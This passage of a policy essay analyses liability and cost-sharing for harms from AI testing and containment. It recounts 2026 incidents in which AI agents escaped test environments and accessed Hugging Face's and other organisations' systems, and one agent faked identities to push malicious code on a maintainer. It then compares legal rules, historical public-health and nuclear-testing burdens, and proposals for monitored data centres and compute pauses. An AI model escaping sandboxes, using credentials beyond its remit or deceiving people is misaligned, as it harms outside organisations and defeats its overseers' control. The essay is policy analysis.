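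Suppose a better sandbox would cost a developer $200,000 and cut the chance of an escape from 5% to 1%. If an escape would do $10 million of damage to outsiders, the better sandbox lowers their expected loss from $500,000 to $100,000. It is worth buying overall, since it prevents $400,000 of expected damage for $200,000. But a developer that never has to pay for the damage saves $200,000 by doing without it.

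OpenAI made a similar trade before its models reached Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI (2026) said it ran the test without its usual filters to measure the models' full hacking ability. It later tightened its controls "at the cost of research velocity", which implies that the looser controls had allowed faster research.

### Who was affected in 2026

OpenAI's agents left their test environment and spent a weekend inside Hugging Face's systems, where they reached some internal datasets and several credentials (the passwords and keys that services use). Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the exposed credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. Its staff worked around the clock, hired outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The filters on commercial models blocked part of their investigation. The company also advised its users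 to replace their access keys and check their accounts, which created work even for people who had no sign of harm.

Hugging Face also did much of the detecting. OpenAI says that its own security team noticed the unusual activity. California, which sued OpenAI in November, alleges in its Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, days late. According to the timeline in Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, both accounts are partly true. By 19 July OpenAI had found an attack inside its own network. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials, heard that Hugging Face had already done so, and only then realised that its own models were behind the break-in.

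The agents also entered four accounts at other online services. They used two during the attack and only read the other two, according to Fortune (2026). A customer of Modal Labs, which rents out computing power, was among those affected.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and reported at the end of July that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The models had mistaken those systems for part of a simulation. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* dates the earliest incident to April and Anthropic's notice to the three organisations to 27 July. Two of them had not noticed anything, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests*. They then had to work out what a model had done in their systems up to three months earlier, and some of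 the evidence may already have been gone.

Britain's AI Security Institute tested agents with internet access and the standard filters turned off to see how they behaved with few restrictions (Mitchell, 2026, *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code*). The institute found that agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. It counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people and used them to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer caught it and refused. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reported that other developers received deceptive emails.

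The institute's technical paper, which Willison quotes, reports no known real-world harm. That seems fair for damage to systems, but the maintainer still lost time dealing with people who did not exist. The paper also says it is unclear how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. If it did not, a simulated project with simulated maintainers might have produced the same behaviour without harming outsiders, but if it did, only a live test could have shown what the model would do to them.

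OpenAI's models accessed four Australian government agencies in June. OpenAI named the agencies, apologised and set up a local taskforce on AI cyber risk in late September, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026). National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* notes that at least one of the websites contained health information. An agency in that position has to find out whether the models accessed anyone's records and, if so, whose. If medical records were exposed, patients could not replace their histories the way Hugging Face could replace its keys.

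These are only the best-known cases. By 1 October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents and was still searching roughly 50 petabytes of data for more, according to CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. Most of these organisations probably suffered little, since OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident the most severe it has found. Each still had to read the notice and decide whether to investigate.

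### The request for $100 million

In late July, Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to publish complete records of what the agents had done and to commit "$100 million worth of computing power" so that Hugging Face's community could build cyber defences. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July, according to Constantin's *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (2026).

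In the latest public statement, from early August, Delangue told CNN that the companies were having "good talks" about the computing, according to the Russian report *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026). He added that a company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the desire for a long lawsuit against a leading AI developer. Since then, no agreement on the $100 million has become public, and neither has any payment to other victims of the 2026 tests.

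OpenAI has given non-financial help. It admitted Hugging Face to its programme for vetted defenders and worked on the investigation. It also published its findings in August and arranged for two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour. This partly meets Delangue's first request, but falls short of releasing every record to every researcher.

The $100 million is hard to justify as compensation for Hugging Face's own losses. If all 200 employees had spent a month only on repairs, at an assumed cost of $20,000 each, the total would have been $4 million. Delangue was in effect asking for a contribution to public defence. The owners of the four other accounts would have received no more from it than anyone else, and the Australian agencies might have received nothing.

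TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* reports that some security researchers blame the incident on a badly configured test environment. If they are right, a large industry-wide response would be harder to justify, but the case for OpenAI to pay the particular organisations it harmed would be stronger, because the mistake was OpenAI's.

### Negligence and the Hugging Face intrusion

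Most injury claims in the United States rest on negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. A victim has to prove that the defendant owed it a duty of care and fell short of it, and that this caused a loss the law recognises. American judges sometimes judge care with a formula from a 1947 case about a drifting barge:

a precaution is required if B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution only lowers that probability, P is the reduction. In the sandbox example, B is $200,000 and P × L is 4% of $10 million, or $400,000, so a developer that skipped the better sandbox would be negligent.

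Hugging Face would have useful evidence. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, about two weeks before the break-in, and that the company missed or failed to act on several other warnings. OpenAI also admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

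OpenAI could argue that its test environment was highly isolated and that the models got out through a previously unknown flaw. It has also complained that California is singling it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. That complaint would be a weak defence, since American courts can find an entire industry's usual practice careless. The bigger difficulty for a claimant is that nobody has settled what counts as reasonable care when a company tests an AI agent.

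A California law in force since January 2026 bars defendants that developed or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI therefore could not use that defence if Hugging Face sued over the breach, but Hugging Face would still have to show that people at OpenAI had been careless.

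Proving this is easier with the developer's internal records. Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that claimants are at a persistent disadvantage over evidence because AI systems are opaque and many companies are involved. A claimant's lawyer would first ask for the same activity records that Delangue wanted for researchers. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, is more optimistic. She told Axios, in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone. An agent that leaves a closed test and enters a stranger's database seems similar, at least when the developer had already received a warning.

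Hugging Face might find it harder to recover its losses than to prove that OpenAI was at fault. American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss, and most of Hugging Face's loss was staff time and consultants' fees. If OpenAI persuaded a court that it had taken reasonable care, Hugging Face would bear the whole cost.

### Strict liability and Anthropic's tests

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. American courts apply the rule to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite, where some risk remains even if everyone takes care. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) proposes extending the rule to advanced AI.

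The sandbox example shows who bears the expected cost under each rule, if courts make no mistakes and victims recover everything they are owed:

| Rule and the developer's response | Developer pays | Outsiders lose |
|---|---:|---:|
| No liability, weaker sandbox | $0 | $500,000 |
| Negligence, better sandbox | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Strict liability, better sandbox | $300,000 | $0 |

The developer buys the better sandbox under both negligence and strict liability. A 1% chance of an escape remains, with an expected cost of $100,000. Outsiders bear that cost under negligence, while the developer bears it under strict liability.

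If one of the three organisations that Claude entered sued for negligence, it would have to find out whether Anthropic or its evaluation partner had made the mistake. Under strict liability, it would need to prove only that the activity counted as unusually dangerous, that a Claude model had entered its systems, and how much the intrusion had cost. Porcaro suggests holding a model's host and its user "jointly and severally" liable, which would let the victim collect the full amount from either company and leave the two to divide it between themselves. If that rule covered both Anthropic and its partner, an organisation that had spent $80,000 on investigators could claim the full sum from Anthropic. Anthropic has said that it is approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but that statement is about fixing its tests and includes no promise of compensation.

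Courts may not accept this. Porcaro concedes that they have traditionally reserved the rule for activities that threaten physical injury or property damage. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, expects courts to refuse to impose strict liability on AI makers if judges regard AI as socially useful. The 2026 incidents also fit the doctrine less well than Porcaro suggests. Blasting is dangerous even when a crew does everything right, whereas Anthropic's tests were misconfigured and OpenAI had missed warnings. Strict liability would still spare victims the expense of proving those mistakes.

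A new European Union directive, due in December, will make it easier to claim compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software. Only people can claim under it, not companies, so it would not help a firm in Hugging Face's position.

Strict liability could also stop useful tests. Suppose the test in the example is worth $250,000 to the developer. Under a negligence rule, the developer pays $200,000 for isolation and runs the test. Under strict liability, it expects to pay $300,000, so it cancels. That is the right decision if nobody else would have benefited, because the test costs more than it is worth. But if the results would have saved other people $2 million by exposing a dangerous ability before release, cancelling is a net loss. This objection is strongest for a public tester such as the AI Security Institute, which earns nothing from a model's sales and publishes what it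 learns. It is weaker for a company testing its own product before a launch, because the company keeps much of the benefit.

Heavier liability might also discourage disclosure. Two of Anthropic's three victims would probably never have known about the intrusions if it had not searched its records and told them. A developer that expects to pay more for each incident it finds has less reason to look. A legal duty to search and notify would help, though regulators would have trouble spotting a company that had searched carelessly.

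### Liability shared among leading firms

Neither rule helps a victim if the defendant cannot pay. A large enough disaster could bankrupt any AI company, and its owners have little financial reason to worry about damage beyond what the company is worth. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that the other leading developers should cover whatever damages the responsible developer cannot pay. He takes the idea from the American state funds that pay policyholders when an insurer fails.

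The Australian agencies would get nothing extra from this scheme for the June incident. They would first have to establish OpenAI's liability under the ordinary rules, and Tran points out that cross-border claims begin with a dispute over jurisdiction and which country's law applies. An Australian mayor once considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to a bribery scandal, but he did not go ahead. If the agencies won, OpenAI could presumably pay for a few investigations by itself, so no other company would contribute.

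The scheme would matter if the same incident had been far worse. For example, agents might have corrupted health and payment records across several countries and caused $60 billion of damage, of which the responsible company could pay only $40 billion. The other companies would owe the remaining $20 billion in proportion to how risky each was. Three companies with risk weights of 5, 3 and 2 would pay $10 billion, $6 billion and $4 billion. Friedman hopes the prospect of such bills would lead developers to watch one another and share safety tools.

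He suggests estimating riskiness from how much computing a firm uses, the size of its models and its AI revenue. These mostly measure how big a firm is. A large developer with excellent sandboxes could owe more than a small one with poor sandboxes, which would weaken the incentive he wants. Past incidents might be a better guide, but counting them would penalise firms that report honestly.

Sharing liability could also make each firm more careless, since others would pay for part of the damage it caused. Friedman's main safeguard is to make the responsible firm spend all its own money before the others contribute. He admits that this might destroy a company the world needs, such as one close to a breakthrough in safety, and suggests alternatives such as treating the other firms' payments as loans. He also accepts that shared liability achieves little if courts rarely find the responsible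 firm liable.

### Losses too small to sue over

The open-source maintainer in the British tests lost too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile. Three hours of work at $100 an hour comes to $300, less than many lawyers would charge to review the case. The same is true of most of the organisations that OpenAI notified. If 100 of them each spent $3,000 checking their systems, they would have lost $300,000 in total, but none would have much reason to sue alone.

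On 29 September Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit law group, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach under California's computer crime and unfair competition laws. Hugging Face is not involved in the suit, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. The group bases its right to sue on the staff time and money it spent responding to the incident. It wants a court order against further unauthorised access, according to Lotz (2026) in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit". Florida's attorney general has also asked a court to stop OpenAI developing new models until a third party has approved its safeguards.

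The law group also objects to a letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority. The group accuses OpenAI of pushing the harm from its own decisions onto others. California similarly argues that businesses and the public should not have to "bear the cost" of protecting themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. This argument is sound for the work that followed a particular intrusion, but weaker for general security spending, most of which organisations need against criminals anyway.

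The main advantage of California's lawsuit against OpenAI is that a state can combine thousands of small losses in one case. The state alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. Its evidence includes OpenAI's admission that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that this figure comes from OpenAI's own reports and is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

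Even if California wins, the victims may receive very little. Civil penalties go to the government, and the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation, OpenAI's two named entities would owe a total of $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court also counted misleading statements to customers. California has also asked the court to make OpenAI return money or property it gained through unfair competition. That might not cover Hugging Face's repair bill, because Hugging Face paid its own staff and consultants, not OpenAI.

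## Local populations that bear costs for distant beneficiaries

Even when a protective measure works as planned and nobody is careless, it can harm some people because of where they live or where they were when it began. Towns with large data centres could be harmed this way if governments gather AI chips in a few guarded places. This is still only an idea, so the best evidence comes from older cases in which governments protected many people in ways that harmed a few.

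Four questions help compare the cases: who bore the burden, who gained, whether those burdened could refuse or leave, and what they received in return. The losses range from a hotel bill in Australia to the contamination of Pacific islands.

### Paying for one's own quarantine

On 27 March 2020 the Australian government announced that everyone arriving from abroad would have to spend 14 days in supervised quarantine, usually in a hotel. The rule took effect within 48 hours. State and territory governments ran the scheme and at first paid for it. In July most of them began charging travellers, generally around A$3,000 per adult, with lower fees for additional adults and children sharing a room. They argued that Australians had already had enough time to come home and that the fee would spare taxpayers the expense.

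*Reciprocity, Fairness and the Financial Burden of Undertaking COVID-19 Hotel Quarantine* (Pahlman, Williams and colleagues, 2023) is a thematic analysis of phone and video interviews with 58 citizens and residents who went through hotel quarantine between March 2020 and January 2021. Of these, 26 came home before the fees began and 32 after. The researchers recruited them mainly through Facebook groups about hotel quarantine and by word of mouth.

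The interviewees broadly supported quarantine but disagreed about the fee. For many, it came on top of other losses. One had put A$26,000 of flights on credit cards, then got an A$3,000 quarantine bill with a month to pay. Another, who came home before the fees were introduced, spent close to A$1,000 on food because the hotel's meals were inadequate. Travellers could ask for a hardship waiver, but usually only after the invoice arrived, so they didn't know what they would owe when they decided whether to fly. A man who had chosen to travel abroad during the pandemic thought it reasonable that he should pay. Others asked why they should pay for something that protected everybody else.

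People who join Facebook groups about quarantine are probably angrier about it than most people, and 58 interviews cannot show what share of travellers struggled to pay. But the study missed people who stayed abroad because they could not afford to return, and they may have lost the most.

Hotel quarantine benefited the public, but very few of the travellers it confined were dangerous. Jamrozik (2022), in *Public health ethics*, reports that fewer than 1% of them tested positive, so more than 297,000 of over 300,000 had not caught the virus before or during their journey. Quarantine still had a purpose, because officials could not tell at the airport who was infected, but at least 99 uninfected people were confined for 14 days for each infected one.

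If 300,000 travellers had each paid A$3,000, the total would have been A$900 million, or about A$35 for each of Australia's roughly 26 million people. The real total was lower, since early arrivals paid nothing and children paid less. Paying A$3,000 put some travellers in debt, whereas few taxpayers would have noticed an extra A$35.

Travellers could avoid the fee only by staying away, and many who wanted to come home before it began could not, because the government capped arrivals and airlines cancelled flights. More than 45,000 Australians were still stranded abroad in October 2021. Those who paid the fee got a room and meals. Many had also missed the wage support that the government paid to workers in Australia.

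Article 40 of the International Health Regulations, which bind Australia, forbids governments to charge travellers for quarantine that protects public health. Pahlman and colleagues conclude that Australia appears to have broken this rule. They also argue that the fee violated the principle of reciprocity, which holds that people who carry a burden to protect others are owed a fitting return. They accept that the scheme used money governments could have spent on other things. New South Wales spent A$65 million on it in the first half of 2020, and Victoria spent about A$195 million by the end of September. They answer that an outbreak in an unvaccinated population would probably have cost more, which is a good reason for quarantine but doesn't settle who should pay for it.

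### Travel bans after the Omicron report

South Africa told the World Health Organization (WHO) about the Omicron variant of the coronavirus on 24 November 2021, as soon as its national laboratory identified it. The next day Britain announced a ban on travellers from South Africa, Botswana, Eswatini, Lesotho, Namibia and Zimbabwe, according to Business Day's *Travel operators lose nearly R1bn as world bans SA over Omicron variant* (2021). When WHO protested against such bans, only two of the southern African countries subject to them had detected the variant, and the others faced bans because of their neighbours.

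By 13 December, 90 countries had imposed travel bans, according to *Swift air travel recovery in South Africa as restrictions ease* (2022) by IATA, the airlines' trade association. Sales of tickets to, from and within South Africa fell from about 45% of their pre-pandemic level to about 7% in the first week of December. According to Travel News' *Inbound tourism's loss is over R1bn*, two trade bodies surveyed just over 600 hotels, tour operators and other members, which had lost more than 1 billion rand in bookings within days. That was about $62 million, or roughly $100,000 for each business that replied. The total excluded airlines' losses and what visitors would have spent after arriving, according to Thomson Reuters Foundation (2021).

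The trade bodies were campaigning against the bans, so they had reason to publish a large number. Some visitors would have cancelled anyway, because infections were rising fast. IATA found that domestic bookings fell too, to 22% of their 2019 level, and foreign bans can explain only part of that. But the bans did damage that lasted after they were lifted. Britain lifted its ban on 15 December, and the head of one hotel group told Travel News that lifting it had made no difference to bookings.

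Britain's gain from the restrictions is harder to establish. Tsui, McCrone and colleagues (2023), in *Genomic assessment of invasion dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.1*, compared 115,622 virus genomes and traced more than 6,000 separate arrivals of Omicron in England. Six of the eight largest chains of infection probably began before the restrictions took effect on 26 November. Afterwards, travellers kept bringing the variant in from other countries, where it was by then spreading. *Investigation of an international water polo tournament in Czechia* found that Omicron had been circulating in Europe for several weeks before South Africa identified it.

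The bans may still have been useful. Tsui and colleagues did not try to measure the bans' effect on the number of infections, and even a short delay might have let England give more people booster vaccinations. But a ban on a few countries could not do much once the virus was arriving from many others.

South African hotels had no way to refuse the travel bans, and their country got little in return for its openness. WHO commended the governments of South Africa and Botswana for their speed and transparency, and offered more staff and money for sequencing. South Africa's foreign ministry, DIRCO, called the bans "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing" in *South Africa’s response to travel restrictions imposed by several countries* (2021). Manufacturers later used shared genomic data to make vaccines tailored to Omicron, and *The End of the Beginning* notes that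 patients in southern Africa were often the last to get them.

### Why penalties discourage reporting

A country that sees another lose a tourist season after reporting a danger may keep quiet about its own. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) tested this with meningitis in Africa. After an outbreak at the 1987 Hajj, the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia made vaccination compulsory for pilgrims. The vaccine cost $55, which many could not afford, and the Saudi authorities reportedly concentrated on travellers from countries where the disease was common. A government that reported cases could therefore make the pilgrimage harder for its own citizens. The incentive reversed in 1996, when a group formed by WHO began supplying subsidised vaccine to countries that could show they had an epidemic.

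The study tracked how many of 54 African countries reported any meningitis each year from 1980 to 2002. Under the Saudi rule, the share reporting fell by about 5 percentage points a year (two to three countries) relative to the earlier trend. Once reporting brought vaccine, the share rose by about 6 points a year relative to that trend. The fall was concentrated outside the "meningitis belt", the 21 countries with a history of large epidemics, where no one would have believed a claim of no meningitis.

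The evidence that rewards work is stronger than the evidence that penalties do harm. When Laxminarayan and colleagues used measles reports to adjust for other changes in African health systems, the fall shrank to about 3 points and became statistically weak, while the rise remained. WHO also introduced a standard method of reporting meningitis along with the vaccine, which may account for some of the rise. In a study like this, other changes in the same years could always explain the results.

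More recently, *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* (Talwar, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 56 field epidemiologists, who do this reporting. Twenty said that fear of economic damage had a high impact on reporting, and one recalled a cholera outbreak in a tourist town whose officials did not want to declare it. However, 28 said that staff shortages had a high impact, and a promise of compensation won't help a health office that has nobody to write the report. Twenty-five expected rewards for reporting to have a high impact, while 11 expected punishments for silence to have one. The sample was small, and the epidemiologists chose whether to answer.

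### Awards without money in the Marshall Islands

The United States carried out 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958. The tests displaced communities and contributed to radioactive pollution of land and sea, according to UN human rights office research summarised by UN Geneva (2024). The islands were then a UN trust territory under American administration, so the government running the tests also governed the islanders. Americans and their allies gained whatever security the weapons provided.

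In 1954 the islanders tried to refuse by petitioning the UN's Trusteeship Council to stop the tests immediately. The Council heard the petition, but the tests went on for four more years, according to a resolution of the UN Human Rights Council (2022). The islanders could not avoid the harm by leaving either, since having to leave was a large part of it.

In the 1980s, Marshall Islanders sued in American courts for more than $5 billion over U.S. nuclear tests. While those cases were under way, the U.S. and Marshall Islands governments signed an agreement that created a $150 million trust fund and released the United States from all further claims over the tests, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Marshall Islands Sign Deal on Nuclear Testing Impacts*. The agreement also set up the Nuclear Claims Tribunal to decide what each claim was worth. Briscoe (2025) puts the tribunal's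 awards at over $91 million for personal injury and $2.3 billion for property damage, together about 16 times the original fund. In a single decision, the tribunal set the compensation due to the people of Bikini, one of the test atolls, at $563,315,500.

The fund earned more than $300 million on its investments, according to Seed Daily. About $182 million went to the four most heavily exposed atolls and $50 million to health care. That left the tribunal about $73 million to pay out, or 3% of what it had awarded. It had been making initial payments of 5%, but stopped when the balance fell to little more than $100,000, as RNZ reported. The money ran out in 2009, with more than $23 million in injury awards and $2.2 billion in property awards unpaid, according to BenarNews' *UN report highlights scars of US nuclear testing in Marshall Islands*.

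By these figures, injured people received about three quarters of their awards, while owners of damaged land got almost nothing from the tribunal. Part of the atolls' $182 million went to the same communities, so 3% understates what the victims received. The United States also counts other spending. The Congressional Research Service (2005) gave an official estimate of $531 million in compensation and assistance between 1958 and 2004. The US government has since claimed over $1 billion after adjusting for inflation, which is still less than half of what the tribunal awarded.

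The negotiators fixed the size of the fund before the tribunal had assessed a single claim. The awards far exceeded the fund, but the tribunal could not order the United States to pay the difference. The Marshall Islands asked the US Congress for more money, which the agreement allowed if circumstances changed, but the request was still pending in 2022. Narita and Abe (2026) prepared their paper for the UN human rights office, which was still collecting evidence on the islanders' situation almost 70 years after the last test.

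### How location and bargaining power decide who pays

Governments often use location to decide whom to burden because it is easy to check. A border guard can tell where a flight came from but not whether a passenger is infected, so travel restrictions based on origin also affect healthy travellers and countries without a known case. Similarly, the American order of June 2026 affected every foreign user of two Anthropic models because a few might have been dangerous.

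Small groups that carry a heavy burden may fight it harder than the many who each gain a little, and they often lobby well, but they need somebody who has to listen. A hotel owner in Cape Town has no vote in Britain, and the Marshall Islanders had none in the United States. Australians stuck abroad were scattered, and many people at home blamed them for not coming back sooner. South Africa had its own government to press its case and saw some bans lifted within weeks, although falling infections surely helped. The Marshall Islands have had more to bargain with since independence, because the United States wants military access to their waters, but they had already signed away their legal claims.

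Whether the decision-maker bears any of the cost also matters. Britain's government answered to voters who feared the virus, and it paid nothing when a hotel in Namibia stood empty. If it had been required to compensate the hotel, it might still have imposed the ban, but it would have had a reason to lift it sooner and to exempt countries that had found no cases.

### What monitored data centres would add

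A proposal by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, could divide costs in a similar way. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) proposes that governments keep the ability to halt the training of dangerous models. Under his plan, they would forbid training above a compute threshold and move every cluster of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres. They would also track chip production so that new chips went only to those sites. People could still use existing models, and inspectors or devices in the chips would check that nobody was secretly training a stronger one.

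The plan concentrates on training because it is easier to monitor. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a cluster of a few can run the finished model. Barnett expects his immediate recommendations, such as tracking chips and developing ways to monitor them, to impose "relatively small costs today". His paper doesn't consider the towns that would be near the data centres.

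Large data centres already burden the towns that host them. They draw a great deal of electricity and may use local water for cooling, and residents commonly object to the noise, the new power lines and the possible effect on their bills. These burdens would remain even if every plan to monitor chips were dropped, so they should not be attributed to containment. Containment would add only the burden of chips moved to a town because of containment rules, and of the security around those chips.

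The added load might be modest on average. According to Barnett, relatively few large data centres already hold the vast majority of AI computing power. If they had 90% of it, moving in the other 10% would raise their load by about 11%. Total electricity demand would hardly change, since the places that gave up chips would need less. But the increase could be much larger in a town that receives most of the relocated chips, perhaps because it has an army base or spare capacity on its power lines.

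Suppose a utility spends $300 million on power lines for a large data centre and recovers the money over 20 years, or $15 million a year before interest. The data centre pays 60%, and the area's 400,000 households split the rest, paying $15 a year each. If chips moved there under the containment rule use a tenth of the site's power, containment accounts for $1.50 of each household's payment. If the government built the site only for relocated chips, containment would account for the full $15.

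Shutting a site down could cost the households more than filling it. Barnett suggests that if states stopped trusting the monitoring, they might, as a last resort, switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival countries confirm that they were off. The owner of the data centre in the example might then stop paying $9 million a year, and each household's share of the power lines would rise from $15 to $37.50. A contract that obliged the owner to keep paying would prevent this, as long as the owner stayed solvent. The town would also lose tax revenue it had planned on, although the site would no longer use its water or make noise.

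The security risk is harder to estimate. A site that holds a large part of a country's AI computing is an obvious target for spies and saboteurs. Barnett also accepts that, in extreme cases, states might have to use military force to stop a country from breaking the agreement. Inspectors would know where the monitored chips were, so the sites would be easy to find if the host government cheated, and that government's decision would put people living nearby in danger. Such a conflict is unlikely, and a working agreement would make it less likely, but the risk would be concentrated around a few towns while the whole world shared the protection.

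A town has more power to refuse than the Marshall Islanders had, at least where it controls planning permission. It can ask for money, quieter equipment or a limit on water use before anyone starts to build. Its bargaining power depends on how many other places would accept the site. If 50 towns are suitable, the developer can go to whichever asks for least. A town has strong bargaining power if its site is one of only five existing sites named in a treaty, unless the national government overrules it on security grounds. Residents can move away, but homeowners who sell after the announcement may have to accept a lower price.

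As with disease outbreaks, a country or company could have reason to hide its chips, since declaring them would mean giving them up or accepting inspectors, and hiding them could let it carry on as before. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand. If owners who gave up their chips got guaranteed access to computing at the monitored sites, they would have less reason to hide them, just as African governments had more reason to report meningitis once a report brought vaccine. This offer would not tempt a state that wanted the chips for secret training.

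### A digital danger has no neighbourhood

The older cases are a good guide to what a host town might suffer from power lines, water use and guards, but a poor one to the danger from the AI itself, which doesn't weaken with distance. Fallout was worst on the atolls near the tests, and an infected traveller in a hotel room put the staff at risk first. But when OpenAI's agents escaped from their test in July 2026, people living near the machines they ran on were no more likely to be victims than anyone else. Hugging Face was exposed because its systems were on the internet.

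A town that hosts a data centre has a claim to compensation for the electricity and water it uses and for the risk of a physical attack, but no stronger claim than anyone else over an escaped model. Refusing the data centre would spare the town the noise and higher bills but leave it just as exposed to whatever the models might do. Moving the chips to a desert would also spare the neighbours these local effects, but it would not make the internet safer.

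Containment can also fail as the Omicron bans did. According to Barnett, the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, small enough for an ordinary portable drive, and nobody can yet prove that every copy of a model is gone. Guarding the building where a model was trained achieves little once a copy is running elsewhere, but people in the surrounding town would still have to live with the guards.

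Most of the other costs of AI containment fall on people scattered across many places. A credit union in Ohio, a biologist in Lyon and a freelance security tester in Lagos may all lose access to the same model, but they don't share a mayor who could bargain for them or a planning office where they could object. They are also harder to compensate than households near a data centre, which a government can find on a map. The government would first have to work out who had been shut out of the model and what they would have done with it.

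## What delay costs the old, the ill and the young

Restricting a model to selected organisations leaves some people without it, while halting work on stronger AI would delay its benefits for everyone. People who died during the halt would never receive those benefits, and some of them might have lived if a more capable AI had found a treatment in time. The number of such deaths would depend partly on what the halt still allowed.

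### What people could still use during a halt

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, contains the draft treaty behind Barnett's plan for monitored data centres. The United States and China would lead it. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second each, they would take 18 days to reach 10^22 and about five years to reach 10^24.

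People could keep using today's chatbots under this treaty, and a hospital would not need permission to train a small model to read its scans. The draft also makes exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars. But developers could not train a new general model even as large as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 whose training took about four times the maximum computation the treaty permits. The halt could last decades, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would mean giving up beneficial uses of AI.

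In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a working paper that proposed a stop of about ten years, enforced through chips. According to Nautilus, which interviewed two of them, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can run a model but are of no practical use for training one. Because running a model doesn't change its weights, a manufacturer could even build an approved model's weights into the circuits. Owners of older chips would have to register them and accept monitoring until the new chips replaced them.

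The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can check on the other. Cheating would be difficult because one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. Training OpenAI's Astra used more than 100,000 chips, probably for four to six months, and a secret project of that size would also be hard to pass off as ordinary chip use.

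Three of the researchers wrote in the Mint article *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that countries could set up "scientific preserves", internationally governed sites where researchers could still use training chips for declared research. The size of these preserves would matter a lot to patients, because one that could train a strong model of how proteins behave would keep open one route to new drugs. The three researchers also warn that the owners of today's frontier models could become monopolists, so users might pay more for ten years for a model that doesn't improve.

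Other plans would give up less. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a temporary pause in which companies might have to use all their computing power to run models for customers, who would then get more of it than they do now. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes waiting until automated AI research crosses a danger threshold, then pushing companies to move resources from the riskiest work into safety or into spreading existing AI. Rodriguez (2026) argues in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that today's models alone could transform science and medicine. If she is right, a halt would lose less than it seems, though nobody has measured how much medical progress today's models could deliver.

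How much a pause harms patients also depends on when it starts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Expert-level AI could work on diseases throughout those five years, so patients would lose much less than in a halt that began today. But computing power would keep growing during the pause, so each year a country that cheated could overtake the other more quickly, which would make a long pause harder to maintain.

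### Why a compute cap only partly slows research

A limit on computing does not stop researchers from finding better ways to use it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 improvements in training methods that went into the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates from the original papers how much computing each took to develop. Limiting researchers to either the computing that trained GPT-2, a 2019 model, or eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half of the improvements. A quarter of them needed almost no calculations, though testing some of these took many chips.

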